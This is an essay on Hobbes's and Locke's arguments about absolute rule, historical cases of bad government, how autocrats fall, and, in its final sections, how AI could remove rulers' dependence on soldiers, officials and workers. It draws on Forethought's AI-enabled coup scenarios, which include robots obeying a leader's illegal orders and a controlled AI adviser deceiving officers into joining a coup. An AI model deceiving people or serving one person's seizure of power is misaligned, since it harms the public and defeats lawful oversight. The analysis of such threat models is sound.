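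Hobbes's claim that a ruler strong enough to protect his subjects is also strong enough to oppress them is a good reply to anyone who trusts paper limits, but oppression sometimes takes more strength than protection. If a million people include 10,000 robbers, an army of 20,000 may be able to deal with the robbers, but it could not hold down the other 990,000 people if they all resisted together. The honest majority also helps a protector by reporting crimes and giving evidence, which it would not do for an oppressor. Hobbes's claim holds if subjects cannot combine, or if the ruler needs a much larger army to keep out foreigners. Limits on the ruler's authority can help subjects to combine, because they give everyone the same sign that he has gone too far.

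Dangerous AI makes the claim more plausible. If one person with the right system could do catastrophic harm, the protector would have to find and stop anyone who might use it, not just beat robbers in the field. That would require knowing what people were doing with their computers almost everywhere and being able to overpower any of them quickly. Someone with that much knowledge and force could also stop his subjects from organising against him. Hobbes could reply that safety requires accepting this power, while Locke could see it as a reason to doubt that people should accept it. Both would agree that nobody can have the protection without creating the power to abuse it.

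In the same note Hobbes answers a second objection, that no Christian king actually has absolute power. He says that they all have it by right but sometimes prudently refrain from using it, because citizens absorbed in their private affairs cannot always be made to do their duty without endangering the state. By Hobbes's own account, then, kings ruled with some restraint partly because their subjects might not cooperate, which is also the claim in step 4 of the restated objection.

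### The right to save one's own life

Hobbes's subjects give up a great deal, but they keep the right to defend their own bodies because nobody can validly promise not to. In chapter 21, Hobbes allows a subject to refuse if the sovereign orders him to kill or wound himself, to submit to attackers, or to go without food or medicine. A subject need not confess to a crime unless he is sure of a pardon. A frightened man who has not enlisted may avoid battle, or send a capable substitute, unless the country needs everyone who can bear arms. Even rebels who expect to die may band together to defend their lives until the sovereign offers them a pardon.

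None of this obliges the sovereign to hold back. Pomona College's *Hobbes on liberty and punishment* explains that a right, for Hobbes, is a liberty, meaning the absence of an obligation. The subject has no duty to submit, but the ruler has no duty to him either and may kill him for refusing. Hobbes applies this even to the innocent, arguing that when King David arranged Uriah's death, he wronged God but did no injury to Uriah. Hobbes sees no contradiction between the ruler's right to punish and the victim's right to resist. In chapter 28 he says that subjects never gave the sovereign a right to hurt them. They laid down their own natural right to hurt others, while the sovereign kept his, which was "not given, but left to him". Ruler and victim then face each other much as two people would in the state of nature.

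Hobbes says a subject may not resist the sovereign to defend another man, "guilty or innocent". Locke allows a bystander to help a victim, but in Hobbes's state that bystander would be a criminal. A ruler who picked his victims one at a time would therefore have to face only one of them at a time.

#### Hampton's criticism

Some royalists thought the right of self-defence conceded far too much. Bishop John Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, called *Leviathan* a "Rebel's catechism". According to a review of Sreedhar's book *Hobbes on Resistance*, the philosopher Jean Hampton later argued that people cannot authorise an absolute sovereign while keeping a right to resist him in some circumstances, and that this problem makes Hobbes's entire case for absolute sovereignty invalid. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) summarises her reasoning: an absolute sovereign needs subjects who give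 up all their rights, as a slave has none against his master, but Hobbes's own psychology and ethics imply that nobody can give up the right to defend himself.

Hobbes lets a condemned subject resist his execution, and *The Rights To Punish and Resist Punishment in Hobbes's Leviathan* warns against treating this right as a harmless concession to desperate convicts. Its effect depends on who decides when a subject's life is in danger. If the sovereign decides, the right is worthless, because he can always declare that the subject is safe. If the subject decides, he may think his life is in danger long before he reaches the gallows, for example when a tax leaves him too little to eat. He then obeys only as long as he judges it safe. The philosopher Alan Ryan, quoted in *Resisting the Scaffold Self Preservation*, thinks Hobbes left individuals the "right to decide whether obedience is worth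 it". A ruler who depends on millions of such decisions does not have absolute power in practice, whatever his rights may be.

Hobbes saw the danger and tried to persuade people to be careful with this freedom. Morgan (1982), in *Hobbes and the Right of Self-Defence*, identifies three attempts, which appeal to gallantry, reasonableness and theology. Morgan argues that all three fail because Hobbes gives passion and will such a large role.

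Hampton's criticism is damaging because rulers need obedience. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that a subject who refuses to kill himself, or to execute his own father, does not frustrate the ruler's power, "since others may be found" who will do it. With human servants, this fails if too many people at once refuse to do something terrible. Machines that always obeyed would remove that risk. Each subject would keep the right to judge whether obedience was worth it, but the ruler's power would no longer depend on that judgement. An AI-backed sovereign would remove the practical instability Hampton identifies, at his subjects' expense.

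#### When protection ends

Hobbes also says that subjects owe obedience "as long, and no longer" than the sovereign has the power to protect them. This rule is clear enough when a king loses a war, but less clear when he robs or kills some of his subjects while he still has the power to protect them. His victims may defend themselves, but Hobbes gives everyone else little reason to think that their own obligation has ended.

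A person whose ruler cannot protect him may look for protection "either in his own or in another's sword". This helps only if he has a sword, or if another ruler is near enough and willing to take him in.

### Rebellion as a natural punishment

The second part of *Leviathan* ends with a list of what Hobbes calls natural punishments, harms that follow from bad conduct without any court to impose them. Intemperance leads to disease and rashness to accidents. The negligent government of princes leads to rebellion, "and rebellion, with slaughter". Chapter 30 describes one way this happens. If a sovereign lets powerful men injure the poor unpunished, the powerful become insolent, and the poor come to hate them and try to pull them down even if the state falls too.

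In the same chapter Hobbes says that no threat of punishment is enough to prevent rebellion, because people who think they are strong enough will fight. The sovereign must therefore have his subjects taught why they should obey. His safety then depends partly on what ordinary people believe, which gives him a reason not to make himself hated.

The reply that fear of rebellion restrains a ruler fits badly with Hobbes's view that civil war is the worst thing that can happen to a people. Subjects can punish a bad ruler only by rebelling, which Hobbes tells them never to do, and by his own comparison they suffer more from rebellion than from bad rule. If they all followed his advice, a king would have no rebellion to fear. Hobbes also names negligence as the fault that brings rebellion, so a cruel ruler who watched his subjects closely and paid his soldiers well might avoid one.

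Earlier in chapter 31, Hobbes explains why God may rule people who never agreed to obey him. God's right comes from "irresistible power". Hobbes says that all men naturally had a right to rule all the rest, but they needed an agreement because nobody could enforce that right. If one man had had irresistible power, Hobbes says, there would have been no reason why he should not rule at his own discretion.

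Hobbes's contract depends on his premise that people are roughly equal. If AI made one ruler irresistible, he would need no contract, and on Hobbes's principles he would still have a right to rule. Hobbes imagines such a man defending other people as well as himself but doesn't explain why he would. Hobbes's own example is God, who justified Job's sufferings by his own power rather than by anything Job had done. A human ruler could have the same right without God's goodness, and because his subjects would be unable to rebel, he would escape the natural punishment for bad government.

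### Tyrannophobia

If absolute rule is as reasonable as Hobbes thinks, he has to explain why so many people hate it. In chapter 29, he blames Greek and Roman histories. Young men read them and credit the great deeds they admire to popular government, while overlooking the civil wars. They also come to believe that killing a king is lawful as long as they call him a tyrant first. Hobbes compares the effect to the bite of a mad dog, which leaves a man tormented by thirst but terrified of water. Subjects influenced by these books need a strong king but recoil from him out of "tyrannophobia, or fear of being strongly governed". In chapter 19, Hobbes says that tyranny is only a name people give to a monarchy they dislike, just as people who dislike a democracy call it anarchy.

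Explaining where a fear comes from does not show that it is mistaken. Someone who learns from an unreliable book that a river is dangerous may still be right to stay out of it. Hobbes also cannot dismiss tyranny as a mere name, since he accepts that sovereigns can act wickedly, even if he denies that they can be unjust to their subjects.

The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2009) gave the idea a modern form in *Tyrannophobia*. *The Nation* credited them with coining the word, though Hobbes had used it more than three centuries earlier. Posner and Vermeule argue that fear of dictatorship dominates American political debate although the United States has never had a dictator or come close to having one. They find it implausible that the fear itself kept dictators away, and think other explanations have better evidence. They conclude that tyrannophobia is irrational and has blocked reforms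 that American institutions need.

This argument is better than Hobbes's because it is based on both the good and the harm the fear does. But one country's history is weak evidence. To find out whether fear of dictatorship helps, a researcher would have to compare countries where it is strong with otherwise similar countries where it is weak. Wealth is one rival explanation. In the debate covered by *The Value of "Tyrannophobia"* (2022), Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao argue that wealth protects democracies from complete breakdown. If it does so because rulers of rich countries need skilled workers, AI might weaken that protection too. Posner's own confidence may also have slipped. In *Thoughts on Trump and executive power* (June 2016), he linked to a piece on the subject and asked whether it made him a tyrannophobe.

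Whether the fear does more good than harm also depends on how long a dictatorship would last. Suppose that blocked reforms keep a country's well-being 1 per cent lower than it would otherwise be, and that a dictatorship would halve it. If dictatorships last 50 years on average, each one destroys the equivalent of 25 good years. The fear then does at least as much good as harm if it removes a 1 in 2,500 chance each year of a dictatorship beginning. If a dictatorship would last 1,000 years, the loss is 500 good years, and removing a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000 is enough.

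| Invented example | Dictatorship lasts 50 years | Dictatorship lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one dictatorship, in good years | 25 | 500 |
| Yearly chance that the fear must remove to be worth its cost | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 50,000 |

A fear of tyranny that was excessive in the American past could therefore be reasonable if nobody could remove the ruler. The calculation can also favour the reform that fearful people blocked. If that reform would have prevented a permanent disaster, such as human extinction, the loss from blocking it would be far more than 1 per cent a year.

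### What the replies assume about the ruler

Hobbes's replies differ in whether they still work for a ruler who can do without his subjects.

| Reply | Needs a ruler who depends on his subjects? | What remains if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Civil war is worse | No | The comparison, though past rulers are a poorer guide |
| The ruler's interest | Yes | His duty to God |
| The regress argument | No | The whole argument |
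| No cure without the risk | No | The whole argument, perhaps in a stronger form |
| The right of self-defence | Its practical worth does | A liberty to struggle |
| Natural punishment | Yes | Very little |

Hobbes can still say that anarchy is worse than any ruler, and with dangerous AI in many hands he may be right. But in chapter 18 he supports the claim by pointing out that rulers get their strength from their subjects, which was true of every government he knew. We can learn little from their record about how a ruler would behave if he got his strength elsewhere.

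The replies that survive are arguments for having a sovereign: war may be worse than his rule, someone must have final authority, and anyone strong enough to keep the peace is strong enough to break it. Hobbes expected the sovereign to treat people tolerably because he would profit from their prosperity, need their service and fear their revolt. If AI allowed a sovereign to rule without needing anyone, Hobbes's case for obedience would still largely hold, but the subjects would have only the ruler's conscience to rely on.

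## Historical cases in which a government was worse than none

Few countries can be used to test Hobbes's claim that civil war does more harm than any government, because governments rarely collapse completely, and when they do, good statistics usually stop being collected. Somalia lost its central government in 1991, and Cambodia went from civil war to an all-powerful regime in 1975, so we can compare each country under different conditions. For the Congo Free State and India, we have no similar period without a government to compare, so they bear only on the narrower question of whether people suffer more under rulers who are not accountable to them.

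### Somalia before and after 1991

Major-General Mohamed Siad Barre took power in Somalia in 1969 and ruled for 21 years. He repealed the constitution, nationalised the land and made even "gossip" a capital offence. His government favoured his own clan and printed money to pay its bills. By the end of the 1980s, it spent less than 1 per cent of national income on economic and social services. Rebels from the clans he had exploited overthrew him in January 1991, and several attempts to set up a new central government failed.

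Leeson (2007), in *Better off stateless*, asked whether Somalis were better off after their government collapsed. He compared the last years of Barre's rule (1985–1990) with a later stateless period (2000–2005) on all 18 indicators for which he could find figures from both periods. Fourteen improved, two got worse, one stayed the same, and he counted the change in income per head as unclear.

| Indicator | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
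|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
| People in extreme poverty | 60% | 43% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 55% |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| Income per head (US dollars, adjusted for prices) | 836 | 600 |

Leeson thinks the figures overstate the fall in income. Factory managers under Barre probably exaggerated their output, much of what the country produced was military hardware, and foreign aid raised the total. He attributes the improvements to the end of plunder by officials. Cattle exports to Kenya more than doubled between 1991 and 2000. Livestock brokers, who are liable if an animal they vouch for turns out to be stolen, charged the same fees in 1998 as in 1988, which suggests that theft had not become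 more common. Clan law and religious courts settled disputes.

The evidence is weaker than the count of 14 to 2 implies. The earlier and later figures often come from different organisations. They put the share of babies with low birth weight at 16 per cent under Barre and 0.3 per cent afterwards. The later figure would be far better than any rich country's, so at least one of the two must be wrong or measure something else. Somalis abroad were also sending home between $500 million and $1 billion a year, which may explain some of the improvement. Leeson replies that Barre had outlawed an earlier system for sending such money, so the growth in remittances may itself be a result of his fall. The national figures also include Somaliland and Puntland, two northern regions that had weak governments of their own. Leeson accepts that his comparison can't establish what caused the improvement.

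He also checked Somalia against its neighbours and found that it had improved more on most of the indicators he could compare. But Ethiopia did better on infant mortality, which it cut by 28.5 per cent against Somalia's 24.4, and on life expectancy, which it raised by 9 per cent against 5.4. Ethiopia had also lost a brutal dictatorship in 1991, but another government replaced it. Somalia may therefore have gained from losing Barre rather than from having no government. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, in *Somalia after state collapse*, used a wider group of African countries and also found that Somalia's relative performance improved while it was stateless, though they urge "extreme caution" with all the data.

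#### The missing years

Leeson leaves out 1991 and 1992, when civil war and drought killed about 300,000 people. He wanted to compare Barre's rule with anarchy after it had settled down, but Hobbes's argument is about years like 1991 and 1992. If Somalia had 300,000 births a year, to take an illustrative figure, the fall in infant mortality would save about 11,000 babies a year. It would then take about 27 years to save as many people as died in those two.

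Anarchy was not to blame for all of those deaths. The drought caused some, and the civil war had begun in 1988, while Barre still ruled. His forces bombed the northern city of Hargeisa, and human rights investigators thought his forces killed 50,000 or more people in the north. Leeson adds that Barre had spent 20 years setting the clans against each other.

Another measure, where people chose to live, is mixed. When the government fell in 1991, 400,000 Somali refugees in Ethiopia went home that year. Yet Skaperdas (2014), in *Peter T. Leeson, Anarchy unbound*, points out that almost 2.5 million of about 10 million Somalis were by then refugees or displaced within their own country. Fighting had returned in 2006, after Leeson's data end, when a foreign-backed transitional government fought the Islamic courts for control of the capital. Between 2010 and 2012 a famine killed about 258,000 people,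 according to a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an American famine-warning network. An armed Islamist group, al-Shabaab, ruled much of the stricken area at the time, so it is hard to say whether the famine counts against anarchy or government.

#### What kind of government?

Skaperdas also objects that a stateless country harms its neighbours, as Somali pirates did for more than a decade, and that small self-governing communities rarely last because organised men with guns take them over. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the economist Dani Rodrik accepts that Somalis may be better off without a state than under a predatory one, but he denies that they could become prosperous that way. Agreements without a government to enforce them work when people can see who has cheated and punish him, which isn't possible among millions of strangers who can easily move on.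 Rodrik knows of no society that became rich without a state.

These objections count against permanent anarchy, which Leeson doesn't quite recommend. He says that a limited government might well do more for Somalia than statelessness, but he doubts that Somalis could get one. In Cato Unbound's *Anarchy Q & A* (2007), he predicts that trying to turn Somalia into Botswana, one of Africa's better-governed countries, would only produce another Barre. He also observes that the three worst disruptions of the stateless peace came during the strongest efforts to create a government. On his account, the prospect of an absolute ruler helped cause war in Somalia because each faction feared that a rival in control of the state would destroy it.

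Leeson cites a study by the economists Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer that supports the ranking Locke's argument depends on. It found that before the industrial age, European countries under "feudal anarchy" did better in some ways than those under absolute monarchs, and countries with limited governments did better than both.

### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, won Cambodia's civil war in April 1975 and ruled until the Vietnamese army drove them out in January 1979. They forced people out of the cities to work in the countryside and executed anyone they suspected of being an enemy. Hunger, exhaustion and disease killed many others.

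Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998, so Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, worked forwards from the 1962 census to estimate the population in 1975, and backwards from the 1998 census to estimate it in 1979. After allowing for births, migration and normal deaths, he counted the people still missing as excess deaths. Since all these quantities are uncertain, he ran 10,000 simulations with different plausible values. The median was 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 per cent of the people at risk, and 95 per cent of the results fell between 1.2 and 2.8 million. His median for violent deaths alone was 1.09 million. Life expectancy at birth had been close to 50 years before the civil war, and he estimates that it fell to about 17 years for females and 8 for males.

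Other estimates are similar. *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia* (Kiernan, 2003) puts the toll at 1.67 to 1.87 million, or 21 to 24 per cent of the population. Kiernan rejects an estimate of 3 million based on mass graves because nobody had counted all the bodies or established how each person died. *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results* (Cambodia Tribunal Monitor, 2010) reports that demographers working for the Khmer Rouge tribunal estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths in a population of about 8 million.

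Cambodia's civil war of 1970 to 1975, which included heavy American bombing, is the obvious comparison. A chapter by Heuveline in the National Research Council's *Forced Migration and Mortality* (2001) puts its death toll on the order of 300,000 or less. Tufts University's *Cambodia* gives similar estimates, along with a much higher one by the journalist Elizabeth Becker that adds up to about 1.1 million, though it is unclear how she arrived at it.

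If the war killed 300,000 people, it killed about 60,000 a year. By Heuveline's median estimate, the Khmer Rouge killed about 510,000 a year, more than eight times as many. Even with his lowest plausible figure for the regime and Becker's figure for the war, the regime killed more people per year, about 320,000 compared with about 220,000.

The war had ruined the country before the Khmer Rouge took over, so a defender of Hobbes could blame it for some of the later deaths. Heuveline raises this problem and doubts that scholars could ever agree on how to divide the blame. But even if we blame the regime only for violent deaths, Heuveline's lowest plausible figure, 728,000, comes to about 195,000 a year, three times the usual yearly estimate for the war. Hobbes could also say that the Khmer Rouge came to power only because of the civil war. That is a good reason to prevent civil wars, but the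 regime was still deadlier than the war it ended.

Cambodia therefore refutes the strong form of Hobbes's claim. It also counts against his argument from the ruler's interest, since the Khmer Rouge depended on their subjects' labour to grow rice and still caused the deaths of a fifth of them. The danger varied between groups, and Kiernan estimates that 36 per cent of the Cham, a Muslim minority, died, compared with about 19 per cent of the Khmer majority.

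### Leopold's two kingdoms

Leopold II ruled two countries in different ways. In Belgium, where he became king in 1865, his acts needed a minister's signature, parliament controlled the budget, and from 1893 all adult men could vote. In the Congo Free State, which the European powers recognised as his in 1885, he ruled by decree and never visited. His state claimed the land it called vacant and made villagers collect the wild rubber that grew there. Soldiers and company agents took hostages, burned villages and killed people who brought in too little. Some soldiers cut off hands to prove they had not wasted cartridges.

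Leopold has come up in the debate on AI because he ruled both Belgium and the Congo. Comparing his rule in the two countries helps separate the effect of his power from that of his character, which comparing a good king with a bad one can't do. His record fits Locke's view that becoming king does not improve a man's character, and suggests that Belgians were safer because of their constitution rather than their king's good nature. But the two cases also differed in other ways. Leopold and his agents thought Africans inferior, few Europeans could see what was happening in the Congo, and some Belgians profited from it.

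Nobody knows how many people died in the Congo. In 1919 a Belgian commission estimated that the population had fallen by half since colonisation began. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), the journalist Adam Hochschild applied that estimate to a 1924 count of about 10 million people and concluded that the population had fallen by about 10 million. An earlier writer, Peter Forbath, suggested at least 5 million. The Belgian historian Jean Stengers thought any figure for the original population was a guess, and the estimated loss depends almost entirely on that guess. If 20 million people lived there at the start, the loss by 1924 was 10 million, but if 12 million did, it was only 2 million.

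The loss also includes children who were never born, people who fled across the borders, victims of sleeping sickness and everyone who died between the end of Leopold's rule in 1908 and the count in 1924. Gaddy and Gargiulo, in *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, find that calculations of this general kind depend too heavily on their assumptions to be informative. Heuveline's work on Cambodia is more reliable because he had censuses from before and after the disaster and calculated how uncertain his answer was.

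It is also hard to say how the Congo would have fared without Leopold. Before his rule it had kingdoms, such as those of the Kuba and the Luba, and many villages with no ruler above them. In the east, traders from Zanzibar raided for slaves. Leopold had promised to stop the slave trade, and his army did defeat the traders in the 1890s. This protected people from the raids, but his own agents also abused them.

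Outsiders did much to end his rule. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition. His campaign and a report by the British consul Roger Casement shamed Belgium into taking over the colony in 1908. The Congolese still had no vote, and forced labour continued, but the worst abuses declined, partly because wild rubber was running out.

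### Famine and self-government in India

Famines killed many millions of people in British India, and independent India has had none on that scale. Amartya Sen, an economist who saw the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child, gave the best-known argument that the famines ended because power had passed to those who might starve.

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Sen argued that people can starve even when there is enough food, because they can't afford it. He calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Yet 2 to 3 million people died as wartime prices rose far beyond rural wages. A government could have prevented this by giving people paid work or food. Sen later argued that elected governments do so because voters will punish them if they fail and a free press makes the failure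 hard to hide. He claimed that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, and contrasted India with China, where about 30 million people died between 1958 and 1961 while officials reported excellent harvests.

India's history only partly fits this pattern. From the 1880s, British administrators had Famine Codes, which told them how to recognise a famine and when to start public works. India had no major famine between 1908 and 1943, so good rules could prevent famine even under a British government that most Indians could not remove. But nothing forced officials to follow those rules, and in 1943 the government of Bengal did not declare a famine under the code.

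After independence, drought struck Bihar in 1966 and Maharashtra in the early 1970s. Maharashtra's government employed nearly 5 million people on public works at the peak, and there was no mass starvation. Bihar's success is more doubtful. The state declared a famine only in April 1967, after an election brought in a new government, and the country relied on huge shipments of American wheat. Researchers still disagree about how many people died there. Better transport and larger harvests later also made famine less likely under any government.

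Other elected governments have done worse. Bangladesh had a severe famine in 1974, a year after an election, and Sudan had one in the late 1980s under an elected government that was fighting a civil war. Critics also cite food crises in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen's defenders can answer that some of these were not functioning democracies, but if they treat a famine as sufficient proof that a democracy wasn't functioning, no evidence could count against his claim.

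Elections also do less to prevent slow deaths from causes such as chronic hunger. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine had caused. A sudden famine makes headlines and embarrasses ministers much more than chronic hunger does, so Sen's argument is strongest as a claim about sudden famines. It supports Locke's preference for a government that people can remove, but it only compares governments with each other, not with anarchy.

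### From the worst cases to the average

Somalia and Cambodia are on this list because their governments were unusually bad. To learn whether government is better than anarchy on average, we would also need to know how much good ordinary governments do. If an ordinary government saves 1 person in 1,000 each year who would have died under anarchy, a regime that kills 21 per cent of its people cancels out 210 years of ordinary government in a country of the same size. The world has had more than 10,000 such country-years since 1950, and very few regimes have killed so large a share, though Kiernan finds that East Timor lost a similar proportion under Indonesian occupation in the same years as Cambodia. At that rate, government would be far better than anarchy on average. But if it saved only 1 person in 100,000 each year, one regime as deadly as Cambodia's would outweigh all the good that governments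 had done since 1950. Scholars still disagree about how much states reduced violent death, if at all, so nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth.

The cases also provide little evidence of how long bad rule lasts if nobody interferes. The Khmer Rouge held power for less than four years, Barre for 21 and Leopold for 23. Leaving Cambodia under Pol Pot was extremely difficult, and it took a foreign army to remove him. Somalis who fled Barre could wait in Ethiopia until he fell. Leopold lost the Congo partly because he could not stop British newspapers from printing what his agents were doing.

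## Rule without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers

Pol Pot, Barre and Leopold all needed other people to carry out their orders. Locke's ruler with 100,000 men at his command would too, since he is dangerous only if they obey. A ruler depends on people's cooperation if they can stop him by refusing to do something he needs. They can cooperate without liking him or accepting his right to rule, so a frightened conscript cooperates as much as a loyal one. According to an old thesis, every government depends on cooperation in this sense, so all rulers are less powerful than they look.

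### The thesis that all rule rests on obedience

The boldest version of the claim that rulers depend on their subjects' cooperation comes from the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which Étienne de La Boétie, later a French magistrate, wrote as a student in about 1548. He was puzzled that a million people would obey one man, often a weak and cowardly one. The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, he argues, and his subjects lend him all the others he uses to watch and beat them. So they don't need to fight him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," La Boétie tells them, and the tyrant will fall like a giant statue that has lost its pedestal.

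La Boétie tells a whole people that they need only wish for freedom to have it. But each person has to decide separately whether to act on that wish, and the claim is true only if nearly everyone acts at once. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and the army found other officers to clear the streets. In Leipzig that October, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

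In *Behemoth*, his history of the English civil wars, Hobbes likewise says that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". He answers the suggestion that an army could make people obey by asking "what shall force the army?", and recalls that the janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's own guards, had killed their master in his palace. Hobbes saw this as a reason to teach people obedience, while La Boétie wanted them to see how easily they could stop obeying.

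David Hume made the thesis more precise two centuries after La Boétie. *Of the First Principles of Government* argues that force is always on the side of the governed, because they outnumber their rulers, so rulers have only opinion to support them. People obey because they think government benefits them, because they think this ruler has a right to power, or because they think he protects their right to their property. Fear can't be the foundation of a tyrant's power, since his own strength "can reach but a small way". Anyone who fears him fears the people who would obey him, and may be mistaken about how many would. This helps explain why La Boétie's million people do nothing. Each may hate the tyrant and still obey, because each expects the others to.

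Hume also limits the thesis. He writes that the sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his mamalukes, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". La Boétie makes a similar point near the end of his essay. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share in his plunder, 600 profit under them, and 6,000 more hold provinces and offices under the 600. Through these ranks, millions gain some stake in the tyranny. A ruler therefore needs some people's cooperation much more than others', and having to keep his guards content does little to help peasants.

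### How autocrats fall

The political scientist Milan Svolik studied who can bring down a ruler by recording how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds left office by unconstitutional means, and he could establish how 303 of those leaders fell.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by government insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
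| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik concludes in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that dictators have two problems: sharing power with their allies and controlling everyone else. His figures suggest that the allies are the greater danger. They could also remove a ruler quickly, since the median leader in his data lasted about three and a half years. According to a review by Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), rulers have to share power to keep support beyond their inner circle, and they use parties, legislatures and cabinet posts to hand out money and influence.

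Coups also account for a large share of removals in other counts. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on how leaders lose power, reports that in one dataset coups made up more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015. Another dataset records 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. The totals vary because researchers disagree about what to count.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, find that coups have removed a smaller share of autocrats since the Cold War, while popular protest has removed more. They think this is partly because Western powers changed their aims. Military regimes made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but less than 10 per cent when they wrote the paper.

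Counting coups and uprisings separately probably understates what crowds can do, because a crowd often wins by persuading insiders that the ruler will lose power. In Egypt in 2013, the army removed President Morsi during enormous protests, and scholars still disagree about whether to call it a coup or a revolution.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolence works better because more people can join in and because soldiers and police are more willing to change sides when they are not under attack. Members of the security forces defected in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns.

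This is weaker evidence for La Boétie than it looks. Soldiers may defect partly because they can see that a campaign is already winning, and people may choose peaceful protest where the government is already weak. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), point out that many campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots, so the contrast between the two methods is less clear than the percentages imply. The success rate has also fallen. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones.

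Rulers fall when enough of the people they depend on stop cooperating, but their fall doesn't always help their subjects. A general who overthrows a dictator may take his place. Insiders protect their own interests, and they protect other people only when doing so serves those interests. The Khmer Rouge always had enough willing cadres to go on killing. Step 4 of the objection says that the need for cooperation restrained past rulers. That is therefore true of how they treated soldiers and officials, but only partly true of how they treated everyone else.

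### What AI would have to replace

In Germany in 1920, refusals to cooperate first helped an attempted coup and then ended it. That March, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. The army's commanders would not fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected government had to flee. Civil servants then ignored Kapp's orders and workers held a general strike, which forced him to give up within five days.

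In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if a leader could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI. They assume that AI has the superhuman skills Davidson forecasts and can control robots capable of manual work. Such systems could be "singularly loyal", obeying one person or a small group regardless of the law. A leader could have this loyalty built into the machines instead of having to earn and keep it, as with human staff.

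#### Force

Forethought treats soldiers' reluctance to follow unlawful orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. In one of its scenarios, a government that fears war rushes robot soldiers into service. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority, and in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders. Nobody has to plan a tyranny for this to happen. The head of state is the lawful commander and has a respectable reason to want his orders obeyed.

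A ruler would need to replace only part of his army with machines. Suppose he needs 10,000 soldiers to hold his capital against a crowd. He has 20,000, but only 6,000 would fire, so he will probably fall. Machines that do the work of the missing 4,000 would save him, although they supply only 40 per cent of the force he needs. The other 14,000 soldiers could no longer stop him by staying in their barracks and would have to fight him. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept everyone else from intervening.

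The ruler would still need all 6,000 willing soldiers, and they could still turn on him. Partial automation would therefore free a ruler from the reluctant majority before it freed him from his closest supporters. This order is bad for his subjects because the soldiers he could do without are the ones who would have refused to shoot.

#### Administration and surveillance

Officials rarely refuse as openly as soldiers. They delay, apply a rule gently, leak a document or ask for written instructions. Replacing them with AI would end this. It would also let a government use more of the powers it already has. Forethought observes that many legal powers go unused because the state lacks the staff to enforce them. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce them all, or enforce them only against his opponents. In another Forethought scenario, officials resign in protest when a popular president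 fills the government with AI loyal to him, but this doesn't stop him because AI can fill their posts.

Surveillance used to require many people, the "eyes" that La Boétie says subjects lend their ruler. In the late 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers, together more than one for every 90 inhabitants. Any of them could have warned a suspect or kept quiet about what they heard. Surveillance by AI that reads messages and watches cameras would need far fewer people, and they would have much less chance to show mercy without their superiors finding out.

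AI could also stop people from refusing orders together. In Hume's account, a tyrant's power depends on what each person thinks the others will do, and Forethought points out that coups often succeed by making their victory look inevitable. If officers all relied on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell each officer that the others had already joined the coup.

#### Economic output

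A general strike works because a government soon runs short of food, fuel, transport and money. Forethought argues that if AI and robots did the work, strikes and civil disobedience might have no effect, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him gain power. He might still have a reason to treat his subjects well, even if they could not force him to.

Hume's claim that force is always on the side of the governed depends on the governed outnumbering their rulers. It would stop being true if machines did the fighting. Machines would also provide a new answer to Hobbes's question of what could force the army to obey. Engineers could build obedience into them, though the ruler would then depend on the engineers.

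### How far this has gone by late 2026

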